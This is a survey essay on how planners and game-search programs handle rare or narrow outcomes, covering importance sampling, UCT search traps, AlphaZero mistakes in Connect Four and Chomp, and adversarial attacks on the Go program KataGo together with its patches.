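A planner can allow for a fixed number of unexpected outcomes instead of ignoring them all or considering every one. *Efficient Probabilistic Reasoning Using Partial State-Space Exploration* (Pineda, 2019) describes a family of reduced models that do this, which Pineda developed with his adviser, Shlomo Zilberstein. One setting is how many outcomes of each action the planner always considers. The rest are exceptions, and a second setting, k, is how many exceptions the planner allows for along any one path before assuming that there will be no more. With the first setting at one and k = 0, the model makes the same simplification as the first version of FF-Replan.

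A small k can cover a lot. Suppose a trip has 20 steps, each of which independently goes wrong 2% of the time.

| Exceptions allowed | Sequences of outcomes to consider | Probability that one of them occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66.8% |
| 1 | 21 | 94.0% |
| 2 | 211 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

Limiting the number of exceptions is different from applying a probability cutoff. With k = 1, the planner considers any single disaster in its model, even a one-in-a-million event that a cutoff would drop. But it ignores every case that needs two exceptions, however likely they are to occur together, such as the skier whose two roads are both blocked by the same blizzard.

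Pineda also found that the choice of which outcomes count as normal is crucial to performance. In the triangular road map, a planner that may assume only one outcome per stretch of road could assume a flat tyre every time. This assumption is usually false, but it keeps the car on roads with spares, although the drive is longer. The most useful outcome to plan for can therefore be an unlikely one. Pineda describes a greedy procedure that learns which outcomes to include, so an engineer need not identify them by hand.

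### Drawing rare events more often

Planners that sample can leave the model alone and change how they draw from it. Importance sampling draws outcomes from a different distribution, q, and corrects for this afterwards. If outcome s has true probability p(s) and cost f(s), the estimated average cost from n draws is

(1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ), with each sᵢ drawn from q.

An outcome that q makes ten times as likely as it really is counts for a tenth as much each time it appears. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every outcome that contributes to the true average.

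For a robot carrying blood, the corridor takes 4 minutes with probability 0.98 and 200 minutes with probability 0.02, when a bed blocks it, for an average of 7.92. If the planner samples the blocked corridor half the time and reweights the results, a clear corridor counts as 4 × 0.98/0.5, or 7.84 minutes, and a blocked one as 200 × 0.02/0.5, or 8. Both values exceed the courtyard's 6 minutes, so a single draw is enough to show that the corridor is worse. The typical error of an estimate from 20 rollouts falls from about 6 minutes with ordinary sampling to about one second with the new distribution.

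The example works well because q is close to ideal. The best distribution draws each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its cost, which is much like the weight in Koopman's rule. Choosing it exactly requires knowing the answer in advance, so in practice someone must guess which events have large costs. A wrong guess takes draws away from the events it missed. If there is also a one-in-a-hundred lift failure that nobody favoured, 20 ordinary rollouts have an 18% chance of including it, but this falls to about 10% when half the draws go to the bed.

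*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds the idea to DESPOT, a planner that searches a sampled subset of possible observations. The resulting planner, IS-DESPOT, draws a fixed number of scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that fix the outcome of every random event. It tries different sequences of actions against the same scenarios. With 5 actions, 10 possible observations and 5 steps, the bottom layer of a full tree would have about 312 million positions, compared with at most about 1.6 million when using 500 scenarios.

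A plan could fit the sampled scenarios too closely, so the planner also applies a small penalty, λ, for each decision point in the plan. The plan keeps a special response to a rare event only if its weighted benefit is larger than the penalty for the extra decision points. Otherwise the planner uses a simple default policy. Importance sampling makes it much more likely that the sampled scenarios include the rare event, but the benefit of responding to it can still be smaller than the penalty after reweighting.

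Luo and colleagues prove that IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's theoretical guarantee for any reasonable choice of q. In their experiments, IS-DESPOT did significantly better than DESPOT on tasks in which rare events have serious consequences. They also give a method for learning q before the robot starts work, because writing q by hand takes detailed knowledge of the task.

In city traffic, the behaviours worth simulating change from moment to moment, so a single fixed q isn't enough. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to choose which behaviours of nearby road users to emphasise in each situation, and its planner uses importance sampling to simulate those more often. The network is trained against the planner to pick the behaviours that would most harm the current plan, while the planner searches for a plan that works well despite them. In simulated crowded traffic, this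 lowered the collision rate compared with earlier planning and learning methods, without making the driving slower or less smooth.

The network can direct attention only to events in the planner's model. *LEADER* models uncertainty about what people intend to do, but not serious sensor noise or people hidden from view. The system can therefore learn to give more attention to a driver who might suddenly turn, but not to a child hidden behind a parked van. The training signal also comes from the planner's own value estimates, so a dangerous behaviour that those estimates wrongly rate as harmless may get little attention. Danesh and colleagues expect the emphasis on bad outcomes to make the system less sensitive to model errors than most planners.

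### Search inside learned world models

Many newer planners learn their model from data. A world model is a neural network that predicts the results of actions, in this case from camera images. The planner has a picture of the goal and scores a sequence of actions by how close the predicted result comes to that picture.

Most of these planners search with the cross-entropy method. In a typical setup, the planner draws 300 random action sequences, scores them and keeps the best 30. It then draws another 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and continues this way until it has scored 9,000 sequences over 30 rounds. Each round samples mostly near the best sequences from the round before, so the planner may never try a low-prior option, such as a good sequence far from those that scored well early on.

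*IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a better model could improve such a planner. It replaced the learned predictions with the simulator's true dynamics and kept the search budget and scoring the same. The test covered 600 episodes on each of two tasks, moving through a doorway into another room and pushing a block to a target. Perfect predictions raised success on the block task from 66.2% to 76.8%, but success on the room task fell slightly, from 87.7% to 85.5%.

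The researchers then checked the candidate plans that the search had proposed in the failed episodes. In 127 of the 139 failures on the block task and 86 of the 87 on the room task, none of the candidates at either of the two points where they recorded the search would have reached the goal. When the candidates included successful ones, the search had usually converged on them, with more than 90% of the set successful, and the planner nearly always ranked one of them first.

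Gao and colleagues' own planner starts the search from a similar recorded demonstration and adds a learned score for promising actions. With the ordinary learned model and the same number of candidates, it succeeded in 94.7% of episodes on the block task and 99.2% on the room task. Directing the search better therefore helped more than perfect predictions did. The researchers limit this conclusion to the two tasks, the scoring method and the budget they tested. Starting from demonstrations may also work less well when the right action is unlike anything in them, which these tasks didn't test.

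Other failures come from how planners score candidate sequences. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the final candidates of two published planners in the simulator to see whether each search had found a successful sequence and whether the planner had ranked it first. The table shows their results for one planner on two tasks, steering a ball through a maze and pushing a T-shaped block, with 144 episodes in each row.

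| Task | Sequences scored | A successful candidate existed | The top-ranked candidate succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 320 | 90.3% | 56.2% |
| Maze | 9,000 | 91.7% | 75.7% |
| Block | 320 | 26.4% | 18.1% |
| Block | 9,000 | 68.8% | 66.7% |

On the block task, the small search failed mostly because it found no sequence that worked, and a larger budget fixed many of these failures. When the planner followed a single plan without revising it, the larger budget raised the success rate from 12.5% to 67.4%. In the maze, the small search nearly always found a successful sequence but often ranked another sequence above it.

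The larger budget also helped in the maze, even though it hardly changed how often a successful sequence was available. Zhang and Li could tell that the cause differed between the tasks because they executed the candidates that the planner had rejected. From the success rates alone, a reader would probably conclude that the small search had missed good sequences in both tasks.

The researchers also separated errors in prediction from errors in scoring. When they scored the images that each candidate actually led to, instead of the predicted ones, most of the ranking error in the maze disappeared. On the block task, the ranking error hardly changed, so better predictions would not have helped much there. Revising the plan along the way can make up for some bad choices. In the maze, it raised success with the larger budget from 77.1% to 91.0%.

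### What an average success rate can hide

Searching the full budget of 9,000 sequences per decision is slow. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that budget planners need. They ran planners with small and full budgets on the same episodes, with the same starting positions and goals. They call an episode broken if the planner succeeds only with the full budget, and rescued if it succeeds only with the smaller one. The table shows their results for one planner over 100 episodes of a task in which a robot moves a cube. With the full budget, the planner succeeded in 85 episodes.

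| Sequences scored | Successes | Broken | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 | 12 | 10 |
| 600 | 92 | 6 | 13 |
| 1,200 | 89 | 8 | 12 |
| 2,400 | 91 | 4 | 10 |

Cutting the budget by 97%, from 9,000 to 300, lowered the success rate by only two percentage points, but the result changed in 22 of the 100 episodes. With the smaller budget, the planner failed in 12 episodes where it had succeeded with the larger one, and succeeded in 10 where it had failed. In the remaining episodes, it succeeded with both budgets in 73 and failed with both in 5.

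The smaller budget may not have caused all 22 changes. The search draws its candidates at random, so two runs with the full budget might also disagree on some episodes. Counting those disagreements would show how many of the 22 changes to expect by chance. The apparent advantage of the middle budgets could also be due to chance. If breaking and rescuing an episode were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would still occur about one time in six.

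Li and colleagues' method accepts a smaller budget only when the paired results give at least a 95% probability that the true success rate has fallen by no more than two points. The budget of 300 failed this test, with a probability of only 50%, and the budget of 600 passed. Across 16 combinations of planner and task, the accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full one but ranged from 3.3% to 80%, so no single reduction would suit every planner and task. In 14 of the combinations, the success rate on new episodes was at most two points below the full budget's. The largest drop was six points.

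The method can accept a budget too early because it checks the results several times and stops the first time they pass. In one run on the block task, it accepted a budget of 3,300 after 20 episodes, with a probability of 95.6%. When the researchers later included all 100 episodes, the probability fell to 51%.

The test also measures only the net change in successes, so a budget that turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes gets the same result as one that changes nothing. That is reasonable if all failures are equally serious. If one of the new failures is a delivery of blood and the new successes are deliveries of laundry, the success rate stays the same but the expected loss rises. Weighting each episode by its stakes would correct this for the cases in the test set, but an event that happens once in 1,000 episodes has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a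 set of 100.

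## Game-tree experiments on narrow winning lines

In the planning benchmarks, chance decided how often a neglected case came up. In a game, an opponent can choose that case every time.

### Searching every move or a chosen few

Chess programmers faced this problem from the start. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described two kinds of program. Type A programs examine every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, while type B programs examine only the moves that pass a preliminary test and follow those further.

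A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each side give nearly a billion sequences. Shannon calculated that a type A program would need more than 16 minutes per move to check them, even at a millionth of a second each. A chess master in an experiment he cites considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon therefore preferred type B programs, which use a test to choose which moves to explore, but he warned that the test must not remove moves that merely look bad. A move that leaves a piece open to capture is often very strong, because the opponent can't safely take the piece.

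Most early programmers chose type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, this lasted until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. One of those algorithms was alpha-beta, whose pruning is always safe. If it tries the best moves first, it needs to check only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions three moves ahead for each side. Selective programs also saved time, but they risked missing a reply that lost the game. The supercomputer program Cray Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1992) reports that the time saved was often not worth the risk, and that the practice was dropped once Cray Blitz ran on a faster computer.

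A full search still misses anything beyond its depth limit. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting error the horizon effect. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* illustrates it with a white bishop that black pawns are certain to capture, and a program that searches about three half-moves (moves by one side) ahead. Suppose Black would take the bishop on the second half-move. If White first makes a threat that Black has to answer, the capture moves to the fourth half-move, beyond the program's search depth. The program may even give up a pawn to make the threat, and then lose the bishop as well.

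Shannon's paper already contained part of the remedy. He proposed that a program should never evaluate a position during an exchange of captures, but play on until the position was quiet. Later programs combined the two types by searching every move to a basic depth and following checks, captures and other forcing moves further. These extensions don't remove any move from the basic search, but the time they take may make it shallower.

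Berliner thought that extensions of this kind were not enough. For his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he built a highly selective program, CAPS-II, whose search trees had 1.5 to 3 branches per position. It regularly searched ten half-moves ahead when the best programs of the time searched five. It solved some problems with long solutions but failed on others that a shallow full search would have solved.

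### Search traps

UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search, is also selective, since it concentrates on moves that have done well. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) tests whether it misses short forced wins. The paper defines a search trap as a position where the player who just moved has given the opponent such a win, and the trap's level as the number of half-moves the win takes. In a level-3 trap, the opponent moves, the player replies, and the opponent wins whatever the reply was. A full search one half-move deeper than the trap's level always finds the trap.

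Suppose a move allows 30 replies. After 29 of them the player wins 60% of rollouts, but the other reply is a forced win for the opponent. The move loses to a good opponent, but its average over the 30 replies is 58%, so it looks better than a safe move worth 50%. If the winning reply scores zero for the player on its first visit, UCT corrects the mistake quickly. The simulated opponent starts to choose that reply more often, and five more visits to it bring the average below 50%.

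The correction takes much longer if the win requires three precise moves, each the only good one among 30. After the first, a random rollout finds the other two only once in 900 tries. The winning reply's average result is therefore almost the same as those of the other 29, so UCT visits it little more often. If 10,000 simulations through the losing move have averaged 60%, it takes another 2,000 straight losses to bring the average down to 50%. A full search would give the move its true value as soon as it found the win.

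Ramanujan and colleagues found that traps are common in chess. They searched positions from 200 grandmaster games for traps of level 5 or lower. After 47 half-moves, about 12% of the positions had at least one move that led into such a trap. This figure doesn't measure how often players go wrong, since the losing move may be one that no strong player would consider.

They then let UCT examine as many positions as a full search would need to find each trap. The table shows its ratings for four boards, one at each level, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

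| Trap level | UCT's best move | Move into the trap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | 0.167 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | 0.032 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | 0.010 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | 0.007 |

UCT ranked the losing move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was very small.

One possible reason is that UCT rarely visited the losing move. To test this, the researchers started the search inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through it. UCT quickly identified the level-3 trap as lost. At levels 5 and 7, its rating usually stayed above −0.15, even when it searched ten times as many positions as the full search needed, although it did find the level-7 trap in some runs. Nearly 70% of the simulations in the level-5 trap went deeper than the forced win, as did nearly 95% in the level-7 trap. UCT had the full rules of chess and searched more than enough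 positions inside the trap, so it failed because it concentrated on the wrong lines.

### Soft traps and a better evaluation

Most chess mistakes lose a piece or a good position, not the game at once. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), the same researchers therefore define a soft trap, in which the opponent can force a large advantage. They searched 50 complete grandmaster games for positions where searches two and eight half-moves deep disagreed strongly about the value of the best move. They found at least one such position in 52% of the games. This figure counts whole games, each with dozens of positions, so it can't be compared directly with the 12% for ordinary traps.

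In one example, Black is in check and a two-level search moves the king into the corner. White then advances a pawn and traps Black's rook. Black can delay the loss for two moves by checking with a bishop, but must eventually give up a queen and a rook for White's queen. An eight-level search avoids this with a quiet pawn move.

Random rollouts are a crude way to judge a chess position, so the researchers replaced them with the evaluation formula from GNU Chess. With 100 simulations, the new version of UCT scored 85.5% against the old version with 10,000. But even with 50,000 simulations, it played only about as well as a two-level full search using the same formula, which examines roughly 1,000 positions. Better evaluation therefore didn't make up for the way UCT divided its budget and combined its results.

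### Trees with planted wins

Real chess positions differ in too many ways to show what makes a win hard to find. Ramanujan and colleagues therefore built artificial games with two options at every turn, and gave the first player a winning plan that depends on two choices, at depths d₁ and d₂. If the player gets both right, it wins whatever else happens. Otherwise the result is a random win, draw or loss. The researchers counted the simulations UCT needed before its value for the starting position rose to 0.7 (a certain win is 1) and stayed there.

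In trees 24 levels deep, the number of simulations closely followed the formula

a·C^(d₁/2) + b·2^(d₁/2)·C^((d₂−d₁)/2)

where a and b are small constants and C is about 2.37. The first term is the effort needed to learn the first critical choice. The second is the effort needed to learn the second choice, multiplied by the number of different positions from which the opponent can make the player look for it. If d₁ stays the same, moving the second choice ten levels deeper multiplies this term by about 75.

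The opponent causes this growth. In a single-player puzzle, a search that finds one good path can keep following it. In a game, once the search finds the right reply to one of the opponent's moves, the simulated opponent switches to another move, and the search has to find a new reply. By depth 20 the opponent has had ten turns with two options each, so the player may need the right choice in 1,024 different positions. UCT's selectivity still works in the sense that it needs far fewer simulations than the roughly one million endpoints at that depth.

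The researchers also built trees in which a bad first move looked good. Moving right lost by force, but the possible endings there had a higher average value than those on the left, where the player could force a win. When both players' winning plans were shallow, UCT settled on the left move after 36 simulations if its first few results favoured that move, and after 148 if they didn't. When the opponent's winning plan was deep, these numbers rose to 560 and 3,800. The player's own win was no deeper than before, but UCT spent longer on the right move before it found the opponent's winning plan.

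Averaging slowed the recovery further. If a position has n visits and an average value of v, raising the average to 0.7 takes n(0.7 − v)/0.3 more visits, even if every one is a win. After 1,000 visits with an average of 0, that is 2,333 more visits. Ramanujan and colleagues considered replacing the average with the value of the best move, as a full search does, but warned that simple versions of this tend to be brittle.

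More exploration helps when the winning move looks worse at first. The researchers analysed a simpler search that gives a fixed share of its visits, ε, to whichever move looks worse. If that is the winning move, the search needs (1 − ε)/ε times as many further simulations as it would if the winning move looked better. With a share of 10%, that is nine times as many. Raising the share reduces this multiple, but it also takes visits away from the winning move when that move looks better.

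### When selective search does better

UCT beat full search when neither program had any chess knowledge. The full search detected checkmates within its depth and evaluated every other position with a single random rollout. Both programs examined roughly the same number of positions, and each pairing played 100 games. Counting draws as half, UCT scored 74% against a two-level search, 94% against a four-level search and 96% against a six-level search. The full search could find every forced win within its depth, and so avoid those traps, but it still lost all three matches, probably because it chose between the remaining positions using single noisy results, whereas UCT averaged many.

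Selective search also succeeded in Go, where a player has many more legal moves than in chess and early programs had no reliable way to evaluate a position. By 2007, a program using UCT had become the first to reach master level on a small board. Ramanujan and colleagues add that Go has few shallow traps. A chess game can end suddenly with the loss of one piece, the king. The result in Go depends on territory across the whole board, so one move is unlikely to end the game abruptly while another leads to dozens more moves.

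Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tested this explanation on mancala, a game of sowing and capturing stones that suits both kinds of search. Their version of UCT used an evaluation formula and best-move values instead of averages. It beat alpha-beta search while examining no more positions. It also did better than a version that used averages, and its advantage grew with the search budget, so the brittleness that the earlier paper warned about wasn't a problem here.

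To isolate the effect of early endings, the researchers also stopped some contests once more than three in every 1,000 positions in the alpha-beta search tree were finished games, and had two identical 16-level searches play out the rest. UCT did better in these shortened contests than in complete games at every depth they tested. A full search gains more from checking every line when games can often end within its reach. When such endings are rare, looking further along the promising lines works better.

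A much larger comparison suggests that averaging hurts search more than selectivity does. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) compares search methods on 22 games, including chess and Go, with about 2,700 matches per method on each game. Every method had ten seconds per move and faced the same opponent. The table gives average scores, from −100 for losing every match to 100 for winning every match.

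| Method | Selective? | How it combines results | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search, improved version | Yes | Best move | −23.0 |
| Best-first search | Yes | Best move | −34.1 |
| Alpha-beta | No | Best move | −54.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with learned evaluations | Yes | Average | −77.4 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with random rollouts | Yes | Average | −93.6 |

The scores are all negative because the opponent was a faster, parallel version of best-first search. In a second round, the tested methods could also evaluate positions in parallel. Ordinary alpha-beta scored −41.8, while a version that kept only the most promising moves at each position scored −11.8, so pruning improved the average result despite its risk. The comparison may favour best-first search, because the evaluations came from a learning program designed to work with it. Cohen-Solal left out AlphaZero's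 search because the other methods had no learned prior.

### Strong and perfect play in solved games

AlphaZero's learned priors and values made tree search far stronger at chess than it was in 2010. Researchers can test whether programs like it still miss narrow wins by using games that a computer can solve exactly.

The AlphaZero program in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* learned Connect Four from 7.5 million games against itself. The researchers then made it play its lowest-rated moves for 100,000 games, to reach positions that its training had probably skipped. They found 52,768 different positions near the end of the game that it badly misjudged. The squared error on these positions averaged 2.36, and mistaking a certain win for a certain loss would give 4. The count doesn't show how many of these positions an opponent could reach while the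 program chose its own moves normally. A modified training method reduced the average error on the same positions by 45%. It sometimes chose moves by the value estimates alone, and added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions that the program had judged inconsistently.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, checked a similar program move by move in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. Chomp has very narrow wins. On a 9 by 10 board, only two of the 90 possible first moves keep a forced win, and on a 10 by 11 board, only one of 110 does.

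The researchers trained each version three times and recorded 60 games of self-play per version on each board. They also tested a version that learned from the exact solver's best moves as well as from its own games, but could not use the solver during play. The table shows how often each version chose one of the solver's best moves.

| Game | Version | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves from random positions |
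|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | AlphaZero | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

On both Chomp boards, ordinary AlphaZero gave away the win on the first move of every game. It played more reliably near the end, when few squares remained. In Connect Four, its first mistake usually came within the first few moves. The Connect Four test is stricter in one respect, because any move that misses the fastest win or the slowest loss counts as a mistake. Some mistakes there were therefore still winning moves, whereas every mistake in Chomp turned a win into a loss.

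Chomp also has only one winning first move on square boards of 9 by 9 and 10 by 10, but AlphaZero found it and then played perfectly in the games that Kong and colleagues examined. The rest of the win is simple on a square board. The first move leaves one row and one column of equal length, and the player then answers each move in one by making the same move in the other. The other boards have no such pattern, so the player has to find a new precise move each time.

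Self-play can also leave a program's mistakes undetected. In Connect Four, the solver rated 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win from 117 of them because the opponent missed the refutation. AlphaZero learns its value estimates from final results, so games like these train it to rate lost positions as good, which makes it less likely to search for the refutation in later games.

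The programs in these experiments learned from only 7,000 games of Chomp or 14,000 of Connect Four, compared with 7.5 million in the earlier Connect Four experiment. Kong and colleagues also didn't vary the search budget. In Chomp it was 800 simulations per move, or about seven for each possible first move on the larger board if divided equally. The failures could therefore come from too little search, too little training, or both.

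The solver's moves helped most in Chomp but did not eliminate errors on the larger board. The version trained with them played all 60 full games perfectly but missed the winning move in 6 of 35 random starting positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it had learned the positions that arise in perfect play but remained unreliable in others. An opponent who moves first can reach one of these other positions immediately by opening with a losing move, while an opponent who moves second can reach one only after the program makes a mistake.

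## Experiments on patching: what happens after one weakness is fixed

When a program misplays a position that any opponent can bring about, its developers have a strong reason to patch it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is an unusually well-documented example. Researchers attacked it, its developer patched it, and researchers then trained new attackers against the patched versions.

### From a passing trick to the ring attack

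In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it learned to win. It learned only from its own moves. To predict KataGo's replies, it used KataGo's network instead of its own. The researchers let it run that network on any position but gave it no access to the weights.

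The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The researchers added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a further move could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. Without search, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, and it won 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits per move, so the rule weakened it only slightly.

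The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs beat it.

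With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving it a head start of nine stones.

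KataGo's model includes all the rules of Go, so it covers every ring position. A larger search budget reduced the losses but came nowhere near eliminating them. The main problem was that KataGo misjudged ring positions even when its search reached them, because self-play had produced very few to learn from.

### KataGo's patch and the next attackers

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring, KataGo's developer David Wu added them to the training, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

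A forum thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, records some of the early effects. In one ring position, the network's prior for the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive versions. In another, one version found the correct move after about 5,000 visits, and the next version needed only about 500. Wu explained in the thread that both versions recognised the move as good after a few visits, so most of the difference came from how long the move had to wait for its first visit. Under AlphaZero's rule, that wait shrinks with the square of the prior, so a tenfold reduction corresponds to a prior roughly three times as high. (The searches also used some random noise, which makes this approximate.)

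A higher prior helps only if the network can accurately evaluate the position that follows. According to Wu, the network had to learn the last steps of capturing a ring before it could correctly value the earlier moves. A version of the network that undervalues several moves in a row may miss the right sequence even with 10 million visits.

By May 2023, the patch had worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games to a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half as much computation as its original training. It then won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues continued the experiments with later networks. The table combines the two groups' results with the 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work.

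| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the patch | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, before the patch | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
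| December 2023 | Ring attack, retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The December 2023 network had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 one, but it still lost most of its games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks that had beaten it. The May 2024 network then lost to an attacker that built a longer, larger ring. It lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for its predecessor, but the two networks faced different attackers, so these figures don't show that the extra patch did harm.

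The patches made attacks harder. None of the later attackers matched the original attacker's results against the unpatched network, and Wang and colleagues needed more computation than before for each percentage point of wins. They thought a lot more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation.

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and plans to capture one back, but Go's rule against recreating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives, which is a disaster for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found the mistake strange because the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches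 more, probably because the whole mistake takes only two or three moves, whereas the danger to a ring can be many more moves away.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to add each new kind of ring by hand, and he kept the share small to protect KataGo's ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues tested a more aggressive method that needs no human to choose positions. They started with the unpatched 2022 network and the original ring attacker, then repeated two steps nine times:

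1. The defender trains until its results against the latest attacker stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself.
2. The attacker trains against a frozen copy of the new defender until it wins most of its games or reaches a limit on computation.

The 18% share is 225 times the share KataGo's patch started with. At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against, but rarely 100%. With very little search, the defenders remained vulnerable even to attacks they had trained on.

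The ninth defender beat all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker, trained against this final defender, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played any of the first eight defenders. They started from an early version of the original attacker that had only just learned to beat KataGo playing with a single visit per move. The new attacker's training took less than 5% as much computation as the defender's, but it won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using yet another kind of ring.

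More search cut this fresh attacker's win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training did not raise it. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the unpatched network at the same search budget, so the nine rounds gave the defender substantial protection. That protection was not general, because the last attacker in the series kept winning at 16 times that budget.

The rings differed in size, position and especially in the small group inside them. These differences are slight to a human player, who can defend against one kind about as easily as another. But nine rounds might not be enough for a program that treats each kind separately. If rings varied in five ways, with three possibilities for each, there would be 243 kinds, and nine patches that each covered a single kind would leave 96% of them open. The real patches must each have covered more than one kind, because the last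 defenders were harder to beat than the first.

### Looking for the cause inside the network

One way to avoid endless patches would be to find out why the network misjudges rings. In another forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu wrote that Go programs differ in how easily an attacker can draw them into a ring, but share the same mistaken generalisation about which groups will survive. Another player objected that nobody had examined the networks' internals to check. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and left it broken in the other. The network's internal activity was fairly similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Patching the network changed its activity in those places in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

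KataGo was then a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues report Wu's suggestion that such a network learns a local way of judging groups that fails on larger ones. For example, it might count the empty points next to a group by passing a running total from stone to stone. On a ring of stones, the total can go all the way round and count the same points again, so a ring with four empty points might look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

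To test whether convolution caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

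The design of the network may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional one trained on the same million human games. Both played 720 games against the original ring attacker, starting from 24 positions in which a ring already existed. The attacker succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one, which had no patch for rings. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo's patched networks also did well against the original attacker before losing to a retrained one.

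KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release that supported them came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, and by late 2026 its highest-rated network was a transformer. These ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, in which ring attacks are unlikely to appear, so they are a poor measure of this weakness. The newest KataGo network in the attack experiments above dates from May 2024. It is not known whether the 2026 networks could withstand a newly trained attacker, and the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume that they could.

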